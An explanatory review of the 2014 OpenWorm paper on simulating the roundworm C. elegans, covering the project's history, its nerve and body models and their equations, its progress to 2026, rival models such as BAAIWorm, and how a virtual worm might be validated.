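# The 2014 OpenWorm paper by Szigeti and colleagues: its plan, its claims and what came of them

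## What the paper set out to do

OpenWorm is a volunteer project, started in 2011, to build a computer simulation of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that lives in soil and eats bacteria. In November 2014 ten of its members described their plan in a short article, *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014). They explained why they thought such a simulation was worth building, what software they had so far, how one might test a virtual worm and why they worked in public. The project often comes up in debates about brain emulation, meaning a simulation of a nervous system detailed enough to reproduce what that system does, but the article proposed something more specific.

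### The worm and its earlier modellers

Biologists know few animals as thoroughly as the worm *C. elegans*. The adult hermaphrodite has 959 body cells, 302 of them neurons. It is transparent, and every individual grows by the same sequence of cell divisions, so a researcher can name a cell and find it again in another worm. Sydney Brenner proposed the species as a laboratory animal in 1963. In 1986, after thirteen years of work, John White published its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, put the number of synaptic connections at about 2,300. The map does not give the strength of a connection or its electrical effect on the receiving cell. In 2014 no other animal had a complete connectome. Researchers have since studied the wiring of fruit flies, zebrafish and mice, among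 others.

The nervous system of a small animal with a known wiring diagram seems like the obvious first one to simulate, and OpenWorm's history page lists several groups that had already tried. Around 1997, a group at the University of Oregon planned a model with a body, every neuron, every synapse and a full set of senses. It published four papers on parts of the model but never finished it. The "Perfect C. elegans Project" in Tokyo got as far as an initial report. Around 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University built a virtual worm that backed away from a poke on the head. Nobody had measured the connection strengths, so they used a machine learning algorithm to pick values that produced the right movement. The virtual worm behaved correctly for reasons that may have had little to do with how a real worm works, and every later attempt, including OpenWorm, faces the same problem.

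### From a tweet to a Kickstarter campaign

OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, tweeted his New Year's resolution to "simulate the whole C. elegans brain (302 neurons)!" He addressed the tweet to the Whole Brain Catalog, where Stephen Larson, then a doctoral student in San Diego, was working. A year later Larson called for volunteers. Idili answered and brought in his colleague Matteo Cantarelli, and the three chose the name OpenWorm during a Skype call. On 24 January 2011 Idili came across CyberElegans, a worm simulation that Andrey Palyanov had started in Novosibirsk in 2007 and that Sergey Khayrulin had joined. Palyanov and Khayrulin agreed at once to merge their work with OpenWorm.

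By May 2014 the code had 36 contributors, according to The Register's *What's that PARASITE wriggling inside my browser?* (2014), and the group was raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Three days before the deadline, Larson (2014), in *Last 2 days for OpenWorm Kickstarter*, counted about 540 backers and $65,000 in pledges. Two hours before the end, the campaign still needed just over $6,000 to reach $120,000, according to Gleeson's *Very nearly there* (2014). It closed on 19 May with $121,076.

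The article was a much drier document than the Kickstarter campaign of six months earlier, which offered backers WormSim, a worm to play with in a web browser. The campaign's pitch, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Kickstarting OpenWorm* (2014), invited them to help create "the first digital organism". Next Nature's *OpenWorm the First Digital Organism* (2014) reported a release scheduled for a year later. The Economist, as quoted in EarthSky's *Crowd-funded project aims to build world's first simulated organism* (2014), described an accurate "digital clone" of the worm.

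### A framework for a family of worms

*Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience* published *OpenWorm* (2014) on 3 November as a Perspective, a format for argument and overview. The article reports no new experiments, and its two figures show software screenshots and a diagram of a possible test. It therefore has no findings to replicate, and critics can assess only its aims, reasoning and expectations.

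Szigeti and colleagues' main aim was to create a general simulation framework rather than "a single model of *C. elegans*". Different groups could use it to build a family of worm models, beginning with the nervous system, each adapted to a particular scientific question. The parts would be interchangeable, so one laboratory could combine very simple neurons with a detailed body to study crawling, while another could swap in elaborate neurons to study a single circuit. The team had begun to build these parts, including a body-physics engine (Sibernetic) and a description of the 302 neurons in the NeuroML format, and planned to join them on a web platform, Geppetto.

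The 2014 paper's use of the plural was fairly new. A year earlier, *Integration of predictive-corrective incompressible SPH and Hodgkin-Huxley based models* (Vella, Palyanov and colleagues, 2013) had given the aim as "an integrative computational model", meaning one simulation that joins models of different processes such as nerves, muscles and body mechanics. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) returned to the singular, describing the mission since 2011 as building the world's first detailed biophysical simulation of the worm. Some of this is probably just phrasing, but it changes what would count as success. A framework succeeds if researchers use it to answer questions, even when no version of the worm is complete, whereas a single definitive worm has to be finished.

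Because the model's parts were interchangeable, Szigeti and colleagues also hoped, as a secondary aim, to learn how the range of behaviour a model reproduces grows with its biological realism. The procedure would be roughly to run the simulated worm with each neuron reduced to a single electrical point, note what it can do, then divide the neurons into several sections or add a chemical signal and see which new behaviours appear. If the crudest version can crawl, crawling does not depend on the details left out. If turning towards food appears only after one particular addition, that addition is a good candidate for the mechanism. They called the understanding they expected "heuristic", which is sensibly cautious. A more detailed model also has more adjustable numbers, so it may reproduce more behaviour because its builders had more to tune. Telling whether realism or tuning was responsible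 would take independent measurements of those numbers.

### The argument for joining things up

Researchers already had the worm's genome, its connectome and a large database of its recorded behaviour. They could also steer a worm by shining a laser on single neurons made sensitive to light, and image activity across the whole animal at once. Several groups had modelled how it moves. Yet nobody could fully explain how its behaviour arises from its physiology. Szigeti and colleagues attributed this to the number and complexity of the mechanisms involved. They argued that if many processes interact to produce a behaviour, studying each alone will miss the effects of the interaction, so researchers should combine their results in a working simulation. Such a simulation could help them choose between rival hypotheses, make predictions to test in experiments and identify gaps in their knowledge.

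Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but its premises show only that separate models are not enough. A joined model might not be enough either, and the available data might not have been the right data for one. Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in their framework, which left out which ion channels each cell has and how those channels behave. (Ion channels are protein pores whose opening and closing shapes a cell's electrical activity.) They said that the software could take in such facts when they became available, and that until then a modeller could use estimates where a hypothesis required them. That is a reasonable way to start, but when a simulated worm fails to crawl, the modeller cannot tell from the failure alone whether a process is missing or an estimate is wrong.

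Szigeti and colleagues looked to the computer scientist David Harel for their larger ambition. His *A Grand Challenge for Computing* (2002) had called for a "full, true-to-all-known-facts" model of the worm in four dimensions, including time. It was to cover the animal's development as well as its behaviour, with an animated body on the screen that users could zoom into, down to single cells or, in places, molecules. Biologists would enter new facts themselves and plug in competing theories to see the effects. Harel thought this would take many groups at least ten years. He and his colleagues had started far from the nervous system, by modelling how three of six precursor cells come to form the vulva. They used "if this happens, that must follow" rules taken from published experiments.

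Szigeti and colleagues took up Harel's challenge but set a more modest goal. They wrote that a perfect simulation of the worm "is not feasible", but that one based on current knowledge could still be useful. They began with the nervous system and its biophysics, and left the development of the embryo to a sister project, DevoWorm. Their goal is closer to Harel's than the word "perfect" suggests, since a model true to all known facts would also be imperfect wherever facts were missing. They don't immediately explain why a perfect simulation is not feasible, but the two obstacles they then describe provide most of the reasons.

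### No single level of detail

Nobody knew how finely a model must represent each part of the nervous system to reproduce the worm's behaviour. Szigeti and colleagues give the example of RIA, a pair of interneurons, which are cells that pass signals between other neurons. In *Compartmentalized calcium dynamics in a C. elegans interneuron encode head movement* (2012), Hendricks, Ha and colleagues found that calcium rises separately in different stretches of RIA's axon, the long fibre of the cell, as the worm bends its head one way or the other. Head motor neurons set off these local signals by releasing acetylcholine. Sensory input changes calcium along the whole axon at once, and the two kinds of signal add together. A single-compartment model, which gives each neuron one voltage and one calcium level, cannot represent these local differences. Szigeti and colleagues concluded that detail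 below the level of the cell matters in RIA but may not matter in every neuron.

Later work on the same cell, RIA, makes the problem a little worse, because it shows that the detail a model needs also depends on the behaviour being modelled. Ouellette, Desrochers and colleagues (2018), in *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans*, held worms in a small chip with an attractive odour flowing past one side of the head and plain buffer past the other, then swapped the streams after a minute. Normal worms kept their heads towards the odour, but worms carrying a toxin that stops RIA from releasing its transmitter showed no preference. In earlier experiments, destroying RIA had left the worm's ordinary wandering search largely intact. A modeller could therefore simplify or omit RIA when reproducing only the wandering, but not when reproducing how the worm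 steers by smell.

In 2018 the review *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* still listed as open the question of how many other neurons work like RIA. Wittekindt, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *An epifluorescence microscope design for naturalistic behavior and cellular activity*, have since recorded RIA's local signals in freely crawling worms. They add that several classes of neuron show calcium events in their axons, which whole-brain imaging misses because it follows cell bodies. Modellers still often treat each neuron as a single compartment. The 2024 model in *Biophysical modeling of the whole-cell dynamics of C. elegans motor and interneurons* does so partly because its builders found no data on where the ion channels sit along the neurons they studied. Sarma and colleagues proposed as a working rule that an integrative model needs no more detail than the individual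 models researchers have already produced. This rule is practical, but it bases the level of detail on existing models, and RIA suggests that modelling the worm may require a different level.

### Signals outside the wiring

The other obstacle is that the worm's behaviour depends on much of its physiology, including a lot that no wiring diagram shows. For example, chemicals around the neurons alter how they respond. Szigeti and colleagues noted that a worm slows down when it reaches food, and that this slowing depends on dopamine. Omura, Clark and colleagues (2012) had also found, in *Dopamine Signaling Is Essential for Precise Rates of Locomotion by C. elegans*, that worms with impaired dopamine production cannot hold a steady pace. The 2014 simulations contained no dopamine, so Szigeti and colleagues said their models would not reproduce its effect on speed. They expected such limits in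 early versions and thought that extensible software would make them temporary.

Even this one adjustment has turned out to involve more than one process. In *Investigation of food entry in C. elegans*, LaVilliers, Dillon and O'Connor (2026) counted body bends as worms approached a patch of bacteria, entered it and stayed for five minutes. Worms deficient in dopamine slowed on contact much as normal worms did, but had not settled to the lower speed by the end. The abrupt slowing on entry depended on serotonin, though clearly so only in hungry worms. Dopamine also acts on many parts of the body. Only eight neurons in the hermaphrodite make it, but Muralidhara and Hardege (2025), in *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*, describe eight known receptors spread widely through the animal, some slow and some fast. Extensible software lets a modeller add these details, but the modeller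 still has to find out what dopamine does to each cell that senses it.

Neuropeptides, small protein fragments that neurons release as signals, are a bigger gap. Szigeti and colleagues noted that the worm has more than 250 of them and that little was known about what most of them do. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues have since counted over 300, from at least 159 genes. An earlier screen of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor pairings had found 461 that work, and they used these results to draft a second connectome. In it, two neurons count as connected if one makes a peptide, the other has a matching receptor and the two lie close enough together. Even under a strict limit on distance, about 34% of all possible connections exist, compared with 2.5% for synapses, and only about 5% of these peptide links join neurons that a chemical synapse also joins. The wiring diagram that made the worm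 attractive to modellers therefore covers a small part of the ways its neurons can influence one another. However, the peptide map shows only possible signals and, like the older connectome, doesn't give their strengths or effects, and much of what Szigeti and colleagues called unknown in 2014 is still unknown.

### What the authors did not promise

Szigeti and colleagues give no completion date, saying only that "a great amount of work" remains. Harel had suggested ten years, and the Kickstarter product had a schedule. Szigeti and colleagues also don't present the worm as a step towards simulating a human brain. They write of simulations, models and a virtual worm, and never use the words "emulation" or "uploading" (copying a particular mind into a computer).

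People close to the project were less strict. In June 2014, *Now Announcing the DevoWorm Project*, a post on the blog Synthetic Daisies by one of Larson's collaborators, called OpenWorm an attempt to "digitally emulate" a simple organism, though by emulation its author meant a working cell-by-cell representation. In one very demanding line, Szigeti and colleagues write that their purpose requires a model that not only behaves identically to the worm but also gets the underlying biology right.

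In 2015 nine of the ten authors turned that line into the project's official goals in a conference abstract, *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015). In the long term, the simulated worm should behave, in a variety of environments, in a way "statistically indistinguishable" from recordings of real worms, and it should be a faithful biological model. They no longer mentioned a family of models, and wrote instead of recreating the nematode "as a virtual organism in a computer". A simulation that met both goals would effectively be an emulation, so readers who took OpenWorm for an emulation project had some basis for doing so, though the 2014 article is a poor source to cite for it. They again set no date, but they added a modest first milestone: a worm that crawls with the right gait, driven by muscle cells with accurate electrical behaviour. The team would check the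 simulation against measurements of real crawling.

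## The layers of the model and how far they were joined

To simulate a worm that crawls because its muscles receive the right electrical signals, OpenWorm needed a model of the nervous system, a model of the body and a way to pass values between them. In November 2014 it had software for all three, but Szigeti and colleagues wrote that the team had not yet connected the nervous system to the body.

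### Three separate pieces

The nervous system was a set of files in the NeuroML format that described the branching shape of each of the 302 neurons and the location and type of every known synapse. The team had made them by combining the connectome with a three-dimensional atlas of the worm's anatomy. Anyone could view the network in a browser or export it to NEURON, a widely used simulator that calculates the electrical activity of cells. The results of a simulation would not have meant much, however, because the model did "not yet incorporate realistic active membrane conductances". These conductances come from ion channels that open and close as a cell's voltage changes, and they largely determine how the cell responds to a signal.

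The body model was more developed. Sibernetic, the physics engine, simulated a worm-shaped elastic shell filled with pressurized liquid, with 95 muscles along its wall. The muscles could contract in response to signals from artificial neurons, which moved the worm through a simulated liquid.

Geppetto was meant to connect the electrical and soft-body simulations. Szigeti and colleagues called it middleware, meaning software that passes data between other programs. It had one module for electrical activity and another for soft bodies. Their screenshots of Geppetto show a single neuron and a block of muscle in liquid. The whole worm body appears only in Sibernetic, whose more advanced features the team was still moving into Geppetto. The abstract makes the two simulations sound more closely joined than this, because it describes a framework that "incorporates both". Vella and colleagues had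 announced a plan to join them sixteen months earlier.

CyberElegans, an older simulation from Novosibirsk, had already joined nerves, muscles and a body in a loop. OpenWorm now describes it as a prototype with 302 identical neurons and fixed parameters that nobody had checked against experiments. The new components were more realistic, but the team still had to join them.

### How the model calculates a voltage

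The conductances missing in 2014 belong to the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which treats a cell membrane as a store of charge with channels that let charge through. The voltage changes at a rate that depends on the sum of all the currents:

C dV/dt = −Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ) − I(synapses) + I(gap junctions) + I(external)

V is the voltage across the membrane and C is its capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change V. The sum runs over the types of channel. For each type k, gₖ measures how easily current flows through the open channels, and Eₖ is the voltage at which that current stops. Each type of channel therefore pulls V towards its own Eₖ, and pulls harder when more of its channels are open. In OpenWorm's current neurons, as described in its *DD002* (2026), potassium channels pull V towards −60 millivolts and calcium channels pull it towards +40. A gap junction, a direct electrical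 link between two cells, pulls each cell's voltage towards the other's.

For most channels, gₖ depends on the voltage, with a delay. When a cell's voltage rises, calcium channels open and push it higher, until slower potassium channels open and bring it back down. Cells with different numbers of the same channels can respond quite differently to the same input. To reproduce a particular neuron's behaviour, a modeller therefore needs to know which channels it has, how many of each, and how fast they respond to voltage.

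### How the model calculates a body

Sibernetic represents the body wall, the liquid inside it and the surfaces around it as small particles. The method, smoothed particle hydrodynamics, estimates the density at particle i by adding up the masses of its neighbours, with more weight for those nearby:

ρᵢ = Σ mⱼ W(rᵢⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the mass of particle j and rᵢⱼ is its distance from particle i. The weight W is proportional to (h² − r²)³ for distances r below a fixed radius h, and is zero beyond it. A particle halfway to the edge of that radius counts for about 42% as much as one at the centre, and a particle nine tenths of the way out counts for less than 1%. The calculation for each particle therefore needs to include only those nearby.

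Water hardly compresses, so its density should stay nearly constant. At each time step, Sibernetic predicts where the current forces will move the particles and calculates the resulting density. Where particles would crowd together, it raises the pressure to push them apart, then predicts again. Palyanov and Khayrulin (2026) write in *DD001* that this usually takes three to seven rounds, and they aim for a density error below 1%. Springs connect the particles of the body wall, and each pulls or pushes with a force k(r − L), where r is its current length, L its resting length and k its stiffness.

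Simulating a worm this way takes a lot of computation. Palyanov and Khayrulin count about 50,000 liquid particles, 40,000 elastic ones and 10,000 for the surroundings. Each step covers 20 millionths of a second, so one second of crawling takes 50,000 steps. They use this method because a worm has no bones, and its muscles work against the pressure of the liquid inside it. Early OpenWorm prototypes made only of masses and springs lacked that pressure, and the team abandoned them. The particle body moves plausibly. Palyanov and Khayrulin give a swimming frequency of about 1.8 cycles a second in the simulation, against 1.74 in real worms.

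Researchers have since used the engine for another animal. *From decision to action* (2021), which Palyanov co-wrote, rebuilt the body of a frog tadpole in Sibernetic and drove it with a model of the tadpole's nervous system. A later tadpole study, *Beyond locomotion* (2025), used 14,141 particles for the animal and more than 33 million for the water. Szigeti and colleagues had hoped for modules that other groups could reuse. The tadpole work only partly fulfils that hope, since Palyanov had helped write the engine and the animal was not a worm.

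### From a nerve signal to a bend

The model links the nerves to the body through the muscles. When a motor neuron serving the worm's upper (dorsal) side becomes active, the model opens its synapse gradually as the neuron's voltage rises, because most worm neurons respond by degrees instead of firing all-or-nothing spikes. The opening rate follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−V/5)), where V is the voltage in millivolts. Its value is about 0.0001 at the neuron's starting voltage of −45 mV, so the synapse barely opens, and rises to 0.5 at 0 mV.

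The open synapse passes current into a muscle cell, which obeys the same voltage equation as a neuron but has different amounts of each channel. OpenWorm's *DD003* (2026) gives these nerve-to-muscle synapses a conductance of 0.5 to 1 nanosiemens, against 0.09 for a synapse between neurons, so that a motor neuron can move the muscle's voltage strongly. As that voltage rises, the muscle's calcium channels open and calcium flows in:

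d[Ca]/dt = −ρ I(Ca) − [Ca]/τ

In this equation ρ is a fixed conversion factor, not a density, and an inward calcium current counts as negative, so it raises the calcium level. The second term removes calcium with a time constant τ of about 11.6 milliseconds. Two simple rules then turn calcium into force:

activation = min(1, [Ca]/[Ca]max)

force = 4000 × activation

If calcium reaches a quarter of its maximum, the activation is 0.25 and the force is 1,000 in Sibernetic's own units. If the calcium channels then shut, calcium falls to 37% of that level in 11.6 milliseconds, which lowers the activation to about 0.09 and the force to about 370. Once calcium passes its maximum, the force stays at 4,000, however strong the signal.

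Sibernetic applies the result to the particles that make up the muscle. The dorsal side of the body shortens, the liquid inside resists being squeezed, and the worm bends towards the dorsal side. If muscles further back do the same a little later, and the lower (ventral) muscles contract in alternation with them, the bend travels down the body and pushes the worm forward. Palyanov and Khayrulin describe the last step differently from *DD003*, as a temporary stiffening of the muscle's springs. The two mechanisms differ because stiffening a spring that is already at its resting length does not make it pull any harder.

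The force of real muscle also depends on its length and on how fast it is shortening. OpenWorm leaves out both effects because the modellers Boyle and Cohen reproduced crawling without them in 2008. Measurements of peak force in worm muscle range from 1.4 to 9.6 billionths of a newton, and the project uses 2.7.

### The joined model of 2018

Four years after the article, the models were linked from muscle calcium to body movement. The nervous system model came from c302, a program that generates networks from the connectome. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) described its four levels of detail in *c302*. At level A, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Level C uses single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley cells, and level D gives cells their full branching shape. Users could also choose which neurons to include. For neurons, at least, this was the adjustable realism that Szigeti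 and colleagues had proposed.

A large gap in the program was that all the neurons in a network shared one set of electrical parameters, and all the muscles shared another. Level D gave each neuron its own shape but not its own ion channels. The program treated a synapse as inhibitory if the sending neuron used the transmitter GABA and as excitatory otherwise. By default, it set the strength of each connection in proportion to its number of synapses in the wiring diagram.

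To show what c302 could do, Gleeson and colleagues built a circuit for forward crawling from 39 neurons and 96 muscle cells, one of which received no input. In a five-second run, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. But the modellers had supplied much of the rhythm themselves. They injected regular pulses of current into the first two motor neurons of the chain to represent a rhythm generator that may not exist in that form. They stimulated the head muscles directly, timing the pulses so that the head kept pace with the rest of the body, and kept a pair of command neurons switched on throughout. Because the model had no stretch sensors, they added excitatory links between neighbouring motor neurons to pass the wave along. They gave every connection the same strength and guessed whether several of them were excitatory or inhibitory.

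Gleeson and colleagues state all of this and say that their guesses about excitation and inhibition need experimental testing. The run shows that a network of Hodgkin-Huxley cells can carry a wave if someone supplies the rhythm and the means of passing it on, but not that the worm's wiring produces crawling, which is the kind of explanation Szigeti and colleagues sought in 2014.

The link to the body was also partial. In the version that Sarma and colleagues described, the modeller set the neurons' voltages by hand. From these, c302 calculated muscle voltages and calcium, and Sibernetic calculated the movement. No information passed from the body back to the neurons, so if the simulated worm bumped into something, its neurons would carry on as before. They wrote that prototype code for "turning on" the simulation existed, but that its level of detail was "inadequate for biological research".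 They thought that better models of the ion channels would make it detailed enough to interest researchers.

Some researchers did use c302 before that point. *On collective behavior in C. elegans* (2025) reports that one group trained artificial neural networks to imitate the whole connectome and tested them on data from c302. Simulated data is convenient because nobody can record all of a worm's neurons under every stimulus. But agreement with c302 shows only that a network has learned to match another model, whose neurons all have the same electrical properties.

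### Where OpenWorm stands in 2026

OpenWorm's February 2026 roadmap describes the current simulation and the next steps (OpenWorm, 2026). The model still has 302 identical neurons, now with graded synapses, along with 95 muscles and about 100,000 particles. It still has only one coupling, from nerves to body. The neurons use four types of channel borrowed from the muscle model, because recordings from worm neurons were scarce when the team built them. Each neuron is a single sphere 5 micrometres across. The team gained electrical activity by giving up the branches that every neuron had in the NeuroML files of 2014.

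The standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. A real worm crawls at 0.3 to 0.8 waves a second, so the run covers about 1% of a wave at most. It is only slightly longer than the time calcium takes to drain from a single muscle. Longer runs are possible, but the software that makes the videos runs out of memory beyond two seconds. OpenWorm calls the movement "emergent", meaning that it arises from the parts without being scripted, but the forward-crawling circuit it presents as validated is the one from 2018, which has an injected rhythm.

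Most of the features that would make the model more like a particular animal are still only proposed. OpenWorm wants to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes, using data on which genes each class has switched on. It would then add touch, stretch sensors and 31,479 interactions between neuropeptides and their receptors. This order makes sense because a peptide affects only cells with the right receptor, so adding these interactions to a network of identical cells would achieve little. The first full test of the closed loop would be tap withdrawal, in which a worm reverses when something touches its head. Sarma and colleagues were already working towards the same behaviour in 2018.

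The roadmap gives target dates for individual milestones, but OpenWorm says it doesn't commit to dates for whole phases. The roadmap sets mid-June 2026 for an automated way to build and test the software, September for the distinct neurons and December for touch and neuropeptides. OpenWorm lists the first of these phases as "Proposed", and the roadmap still needs a founder's approval. The September work depends on the June work, so any delay in the June work would push back the rest.

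### What became of Geppetto

Geppetto succeeded as a general platform for neuroscience software, but in 2018 the version that would combine the worm's nerves and body was still a prototype. Cantarelli, Marin and colleagues (2018), in *Geppetto*, report that developers were using the platform for seven applications, including Open Source Brain, a site for sharing models of neurons, and Virtual Fly Brain, a reference site for fruit fly anatomy. Its modules were easy to reuse, and the three-dimensional viewer written for the first application served all the later ones.

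The working connection bypassed it. A short program reads the calcium levels calculated by c302, converts them into activations and writes them to a file for Sibernetic. This sends signals only from c302 to Sibernetic. For the body to affect the neurons too, the two simulators would have to exchange values as they run.

OpenWorm now lists Geppetto as historical, with the dates 2014 to 2020. It plans to display the worm with Trame, a lighter tool written in Python, the language most OpenWorm contributors use. Geppetto was written mainly in Java, needed a server process for each user and had not kept up with newer browser graphics. A separate set of build and configuration tools would fit the simulators together, which the 2014 design had also assigned to Geppetto.

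### Other teams close the loop

Other groups let the body influence the nerves. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, modelled 279 neurons, leaving out those of the throat, and translated their activity into muscle forces and postures. They also ran the calculation backwards, so that a push on the body changed the neural activity. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes a later University of Washington model with exchangeable modules and feedback from the body's posture. It can move forwards or backwards in response to signals in particular neurons or to outside forces. Its structure is close to that of the framework Szigeti and colleagues proposed, though it has no particle-based body.

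The most detailed comparison is with BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the simulated worm senses the concentration of food around it. This changes the activity of its neurons, which drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what the worm senses next. Each neuron has several compartments, with synapses and gap junctions placed along its branches, but the sensory input is simplified.

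Ma's team used experimental data on the worm's anatomy and physiology. Nobody had measured everything the model needed, so they adjusted values such as the connection weights and synaptic delays until the simulated neurons matched recordings from real ones. Matching recordings constrains a model better than tuning it until it moves correctly, as the Hiroshima group had done twenty years earlier, but a different set of weights might have matched them equally well. The center describes the network as covering all 302 neurons. However, OpenWorm, which plans to adopt the fitting method, lists an extension to all 302 as future work, so the fitted network was probably smaller.

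To reduce computation, BAAIWorm's builders divided the body into 3,341 small tetrahedra and replaced the surrounding liquid with simple rules for thrust and drag at the body's surface. Palyanov and Khayrulin report that the simulated body runs in real time at 30 frames a second. Sibernetic is far slower, and OpenWorm allows about five hours of graphics-processor time for each of the long runs it plans. Palyanov and Khayrulin argue that Sibernetic is still the richer model, because BAAIWorm leaves out the pressure of the liquid inside the worm. They also discuss an even simpler body, a flat arrangement of rods and springs with about 150 variables, which other researchers used in 2012 to reproduce crawling. It takes seconds to run, and OpenWorm wants to use it for quick checks.

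Crawling on a flat surface evidently doesn't require 100,000 particles. A three-dimensional body may still be necessary to simulate deep turns, or to work out how a touch deforms the skin over a particular neuron, and Palyanov and Khayrulin defend Sibernetic on those grounds. But OpenWorm has not yet connected touch to the model's neurons, so the joined model computes much of this detail without yet using it.

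Gleeson, who co-wrote the 2014 article, called BAAIWorm "an impressive body of work" that complements other efforts. OpenWorm's plans now draw heavily on it. The team wants to use its ion-channel files for the distinct neuron classes and its neuron shapes for a first set of five branched cells. They are also considering using its body code, as its open-source licence allows, as a fast alternative to Sibernetic.

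## How a virtual worm should be tested

Szigeti and colleagues expected different groups to build different worm models, so each group would judge its model by the question it was meant to answer rather than by a common standard. OpenWorm would supply two testing tools, one for movement and one for physiology. They also described a test devised by David Harel, in which an expert tries to tell simulated data from real data.

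### Comparing simulated and recorded worms

The movement tool, which they called the movement validation engine, would automatically compare a simulated worm with recordings of real ones. Biologists already compared mutant worms with normal worms in this way. Yemini, Jucikas and colleagues (2013), in *A database of Caenorhabditis elegans behavioral phenotypes*, had filmed 305 strains with automated microscopes, including 76 mutants in which nobody had previously described anything unusual. Their 9,203 short videos yielded statistics on 702 measures, including the worm's speed, how often it reverses and how often it makes an omega turn, a sharp bend in which its body briefly looks like the Greek letter Ω.

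OpenWorm planned to treat its virtual worm as one more strain and run the same statistics on it. Its goal, given on the project page *Movement Analysis*, was to predict 80% of the data on normal worms correctly. The team would tune the model on one set of recordings and test it on another. A good match to the recordings used for tuning might show only that they had tuned the model well.

Szigeti and colleagues acknowledged that the database covers only worms browsing in a layer of bacteria. A model could therefore match every measure in it and still respond wrongly to a touch or a smell. They hoped to apply the same tools to future recordings made in other conditions.

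Szigeti and colleagues said less about the physiological tool. Geppetto would let users extract voltages, ion concentrations and the forces on the body wall throughout a simulation, and biologists could compare these with laboratory measurements. Users could also test a change on the virtual worm before starting a slow, expensive experiment on live ones. But Szigeti and colleagues named no physiological dataset to compare the model with and didn't specify how close the match should be.

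### Does the right behaviour mean the right model?

Szigeti and colleagues gave an argument for concentrating on "macroscopic behaviour", meaning what an observer can see the worm do:

1. Macroscopic behaviour is the end product of all the nervous system's activity.
2. To a close approximation, the function of the nervous system is therefore to produce that behaviour.
3. If a model reproduces the behaviour but not some of the underlying processes, it has still captured the important aspects of the nervous system's function.

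The first two steps are reasonable approximations, although some of what neurons do is hard to detect by watching the worm. For example, a worm that has learned something may behave just like one that hasn't until it meets the right stimulus.

The third step depends on how much behaviour the model reproduces. A model that matched a worm in every environment, and after damage to any of its neurons, would probably have to share much of the worm's internal organisation. But nobody has data covering all those conditions, and Szigeti and colleagues say that no measure captures all of the worm's behaviour. Many different mechanisms could produce the right speed and number of turns on a layer of bacteria.

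Szigeti and colleagues write that identical behaviour is "necessary, but not sufficient", because they wanted to understand how behaviour arises from physiology. A program could imitate a worm's movements without simulating any neurons, but biologists couldn't relate its variables to anything they measure in the laboratory.

The two statements can be reconciled. Under the first, a modeller may leave out a process if removing it makes no difference to behaviour, because it probably wasn't important to the nervous system's function. Under the second, the model must still contain parts that correspond to those of a real worm. But a model can contain 302 correctly named neurons and crawl well while the voltages in those neurons are wrong. Such a model would satisfy the first statement but explain crawling incorrectly. Only the physiological tests could detect this error, and they were the less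 developed half of the plan.

The word "necessary" is also too strong. Szigeti and colleagues wanted to judge each model by its purpose, and a model of crawling can be useful even if its simulated worm never sleeps or slows down around food.

### Harel's imitation game

Worm behaviour offers no single quantity for testing a model, as Mercury's orbit does for physicists comparing general relativity's predictions with observation. Alan Turing faced a similar difficulty with intelligence, which has no agreed definition, and proposed asking whether a human judge could tell a computer from a person in a text conversation. Harel adapted the idea to biological models in 2005 and returned to it in *A Turing-like Test for Modelling Nature* (2013).

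In the test Szigeti and colleagues describe, an expert first chooses the environment, stimuli and features to measure. Experimenters then run the experiment on real worms and an equivalent one on virtual worms, and give the expert both data sets without labels. The expert tries to identify the simulated data, using intuition or any statistical method. If the expert can't do this reliably, the model passes for those conditions.

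As an invented example, suppose an expert sees 20 pairs of recordings, each with one real worm and one simulated worm, and picks the simulated one correctly in 15. Someone guessing would get 10 right on average. The chance of guessing at least 15 correctly is the number of ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 right, divided by the number of possible outcomes:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.02

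If an expert picks out the simulation in 15 of 20 pairs, the model fails. A guesser would do this well only about 2% of the time, so the expert can probably tell the difference. A guesser would get at least 12 right about 25% of the time, but a score of 12 wouldn't be strong evidence that the model is good. An expert who can really spot the simulation 60% of the time would score below 15 in about 87% of such tests, so a model can pass simply because the test was short. Over 200 pairs, the same expert would average 120 correct answers, which a guesser would reach only about 0.3% of the time.

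The result also depends on what the expert asks to see. A simulated worm that crawls at the right speed but never makes an omega turn may pass if the expert sees only average speeds, but it will fail if the recordings are long and include turns. A model without dopamine might pass on an even layer of bacteria and fail at the edge of a patch of food, where a real worm slows down. Szigeti and colleagues suggested progressively harder settings, from a plain dish to three-dimensional soil, and eventually tests of sleep and learning. The expert could presumably ask for neural activity too, which would extend the test to physiology as well as behaviour.

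Harel treated passing the test as a sign of a "complete model", which seems too strong because the result covers only the chosen conditions. He accepted that later knowledge could give experts new ways to spot a simulation. A similar test of a fish model, an online game played by more than 1,700 people, shows how much the choice of features matters. According to R&D World's *Online Game Reveals Something Fishy about Mathematical Models* (2015), the model matched the statistical properties of real fish movement, but both experts and the public could still tell the simulated fish from the real ones.

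OpenWorm did not plan to run Harel's test, though it offered technical support to any group that wanted to. Szigeti and colleagues included the test mainly to help think about their secondary aim, which was to learn how the range of behaviour grows as a model becomes more realistic.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

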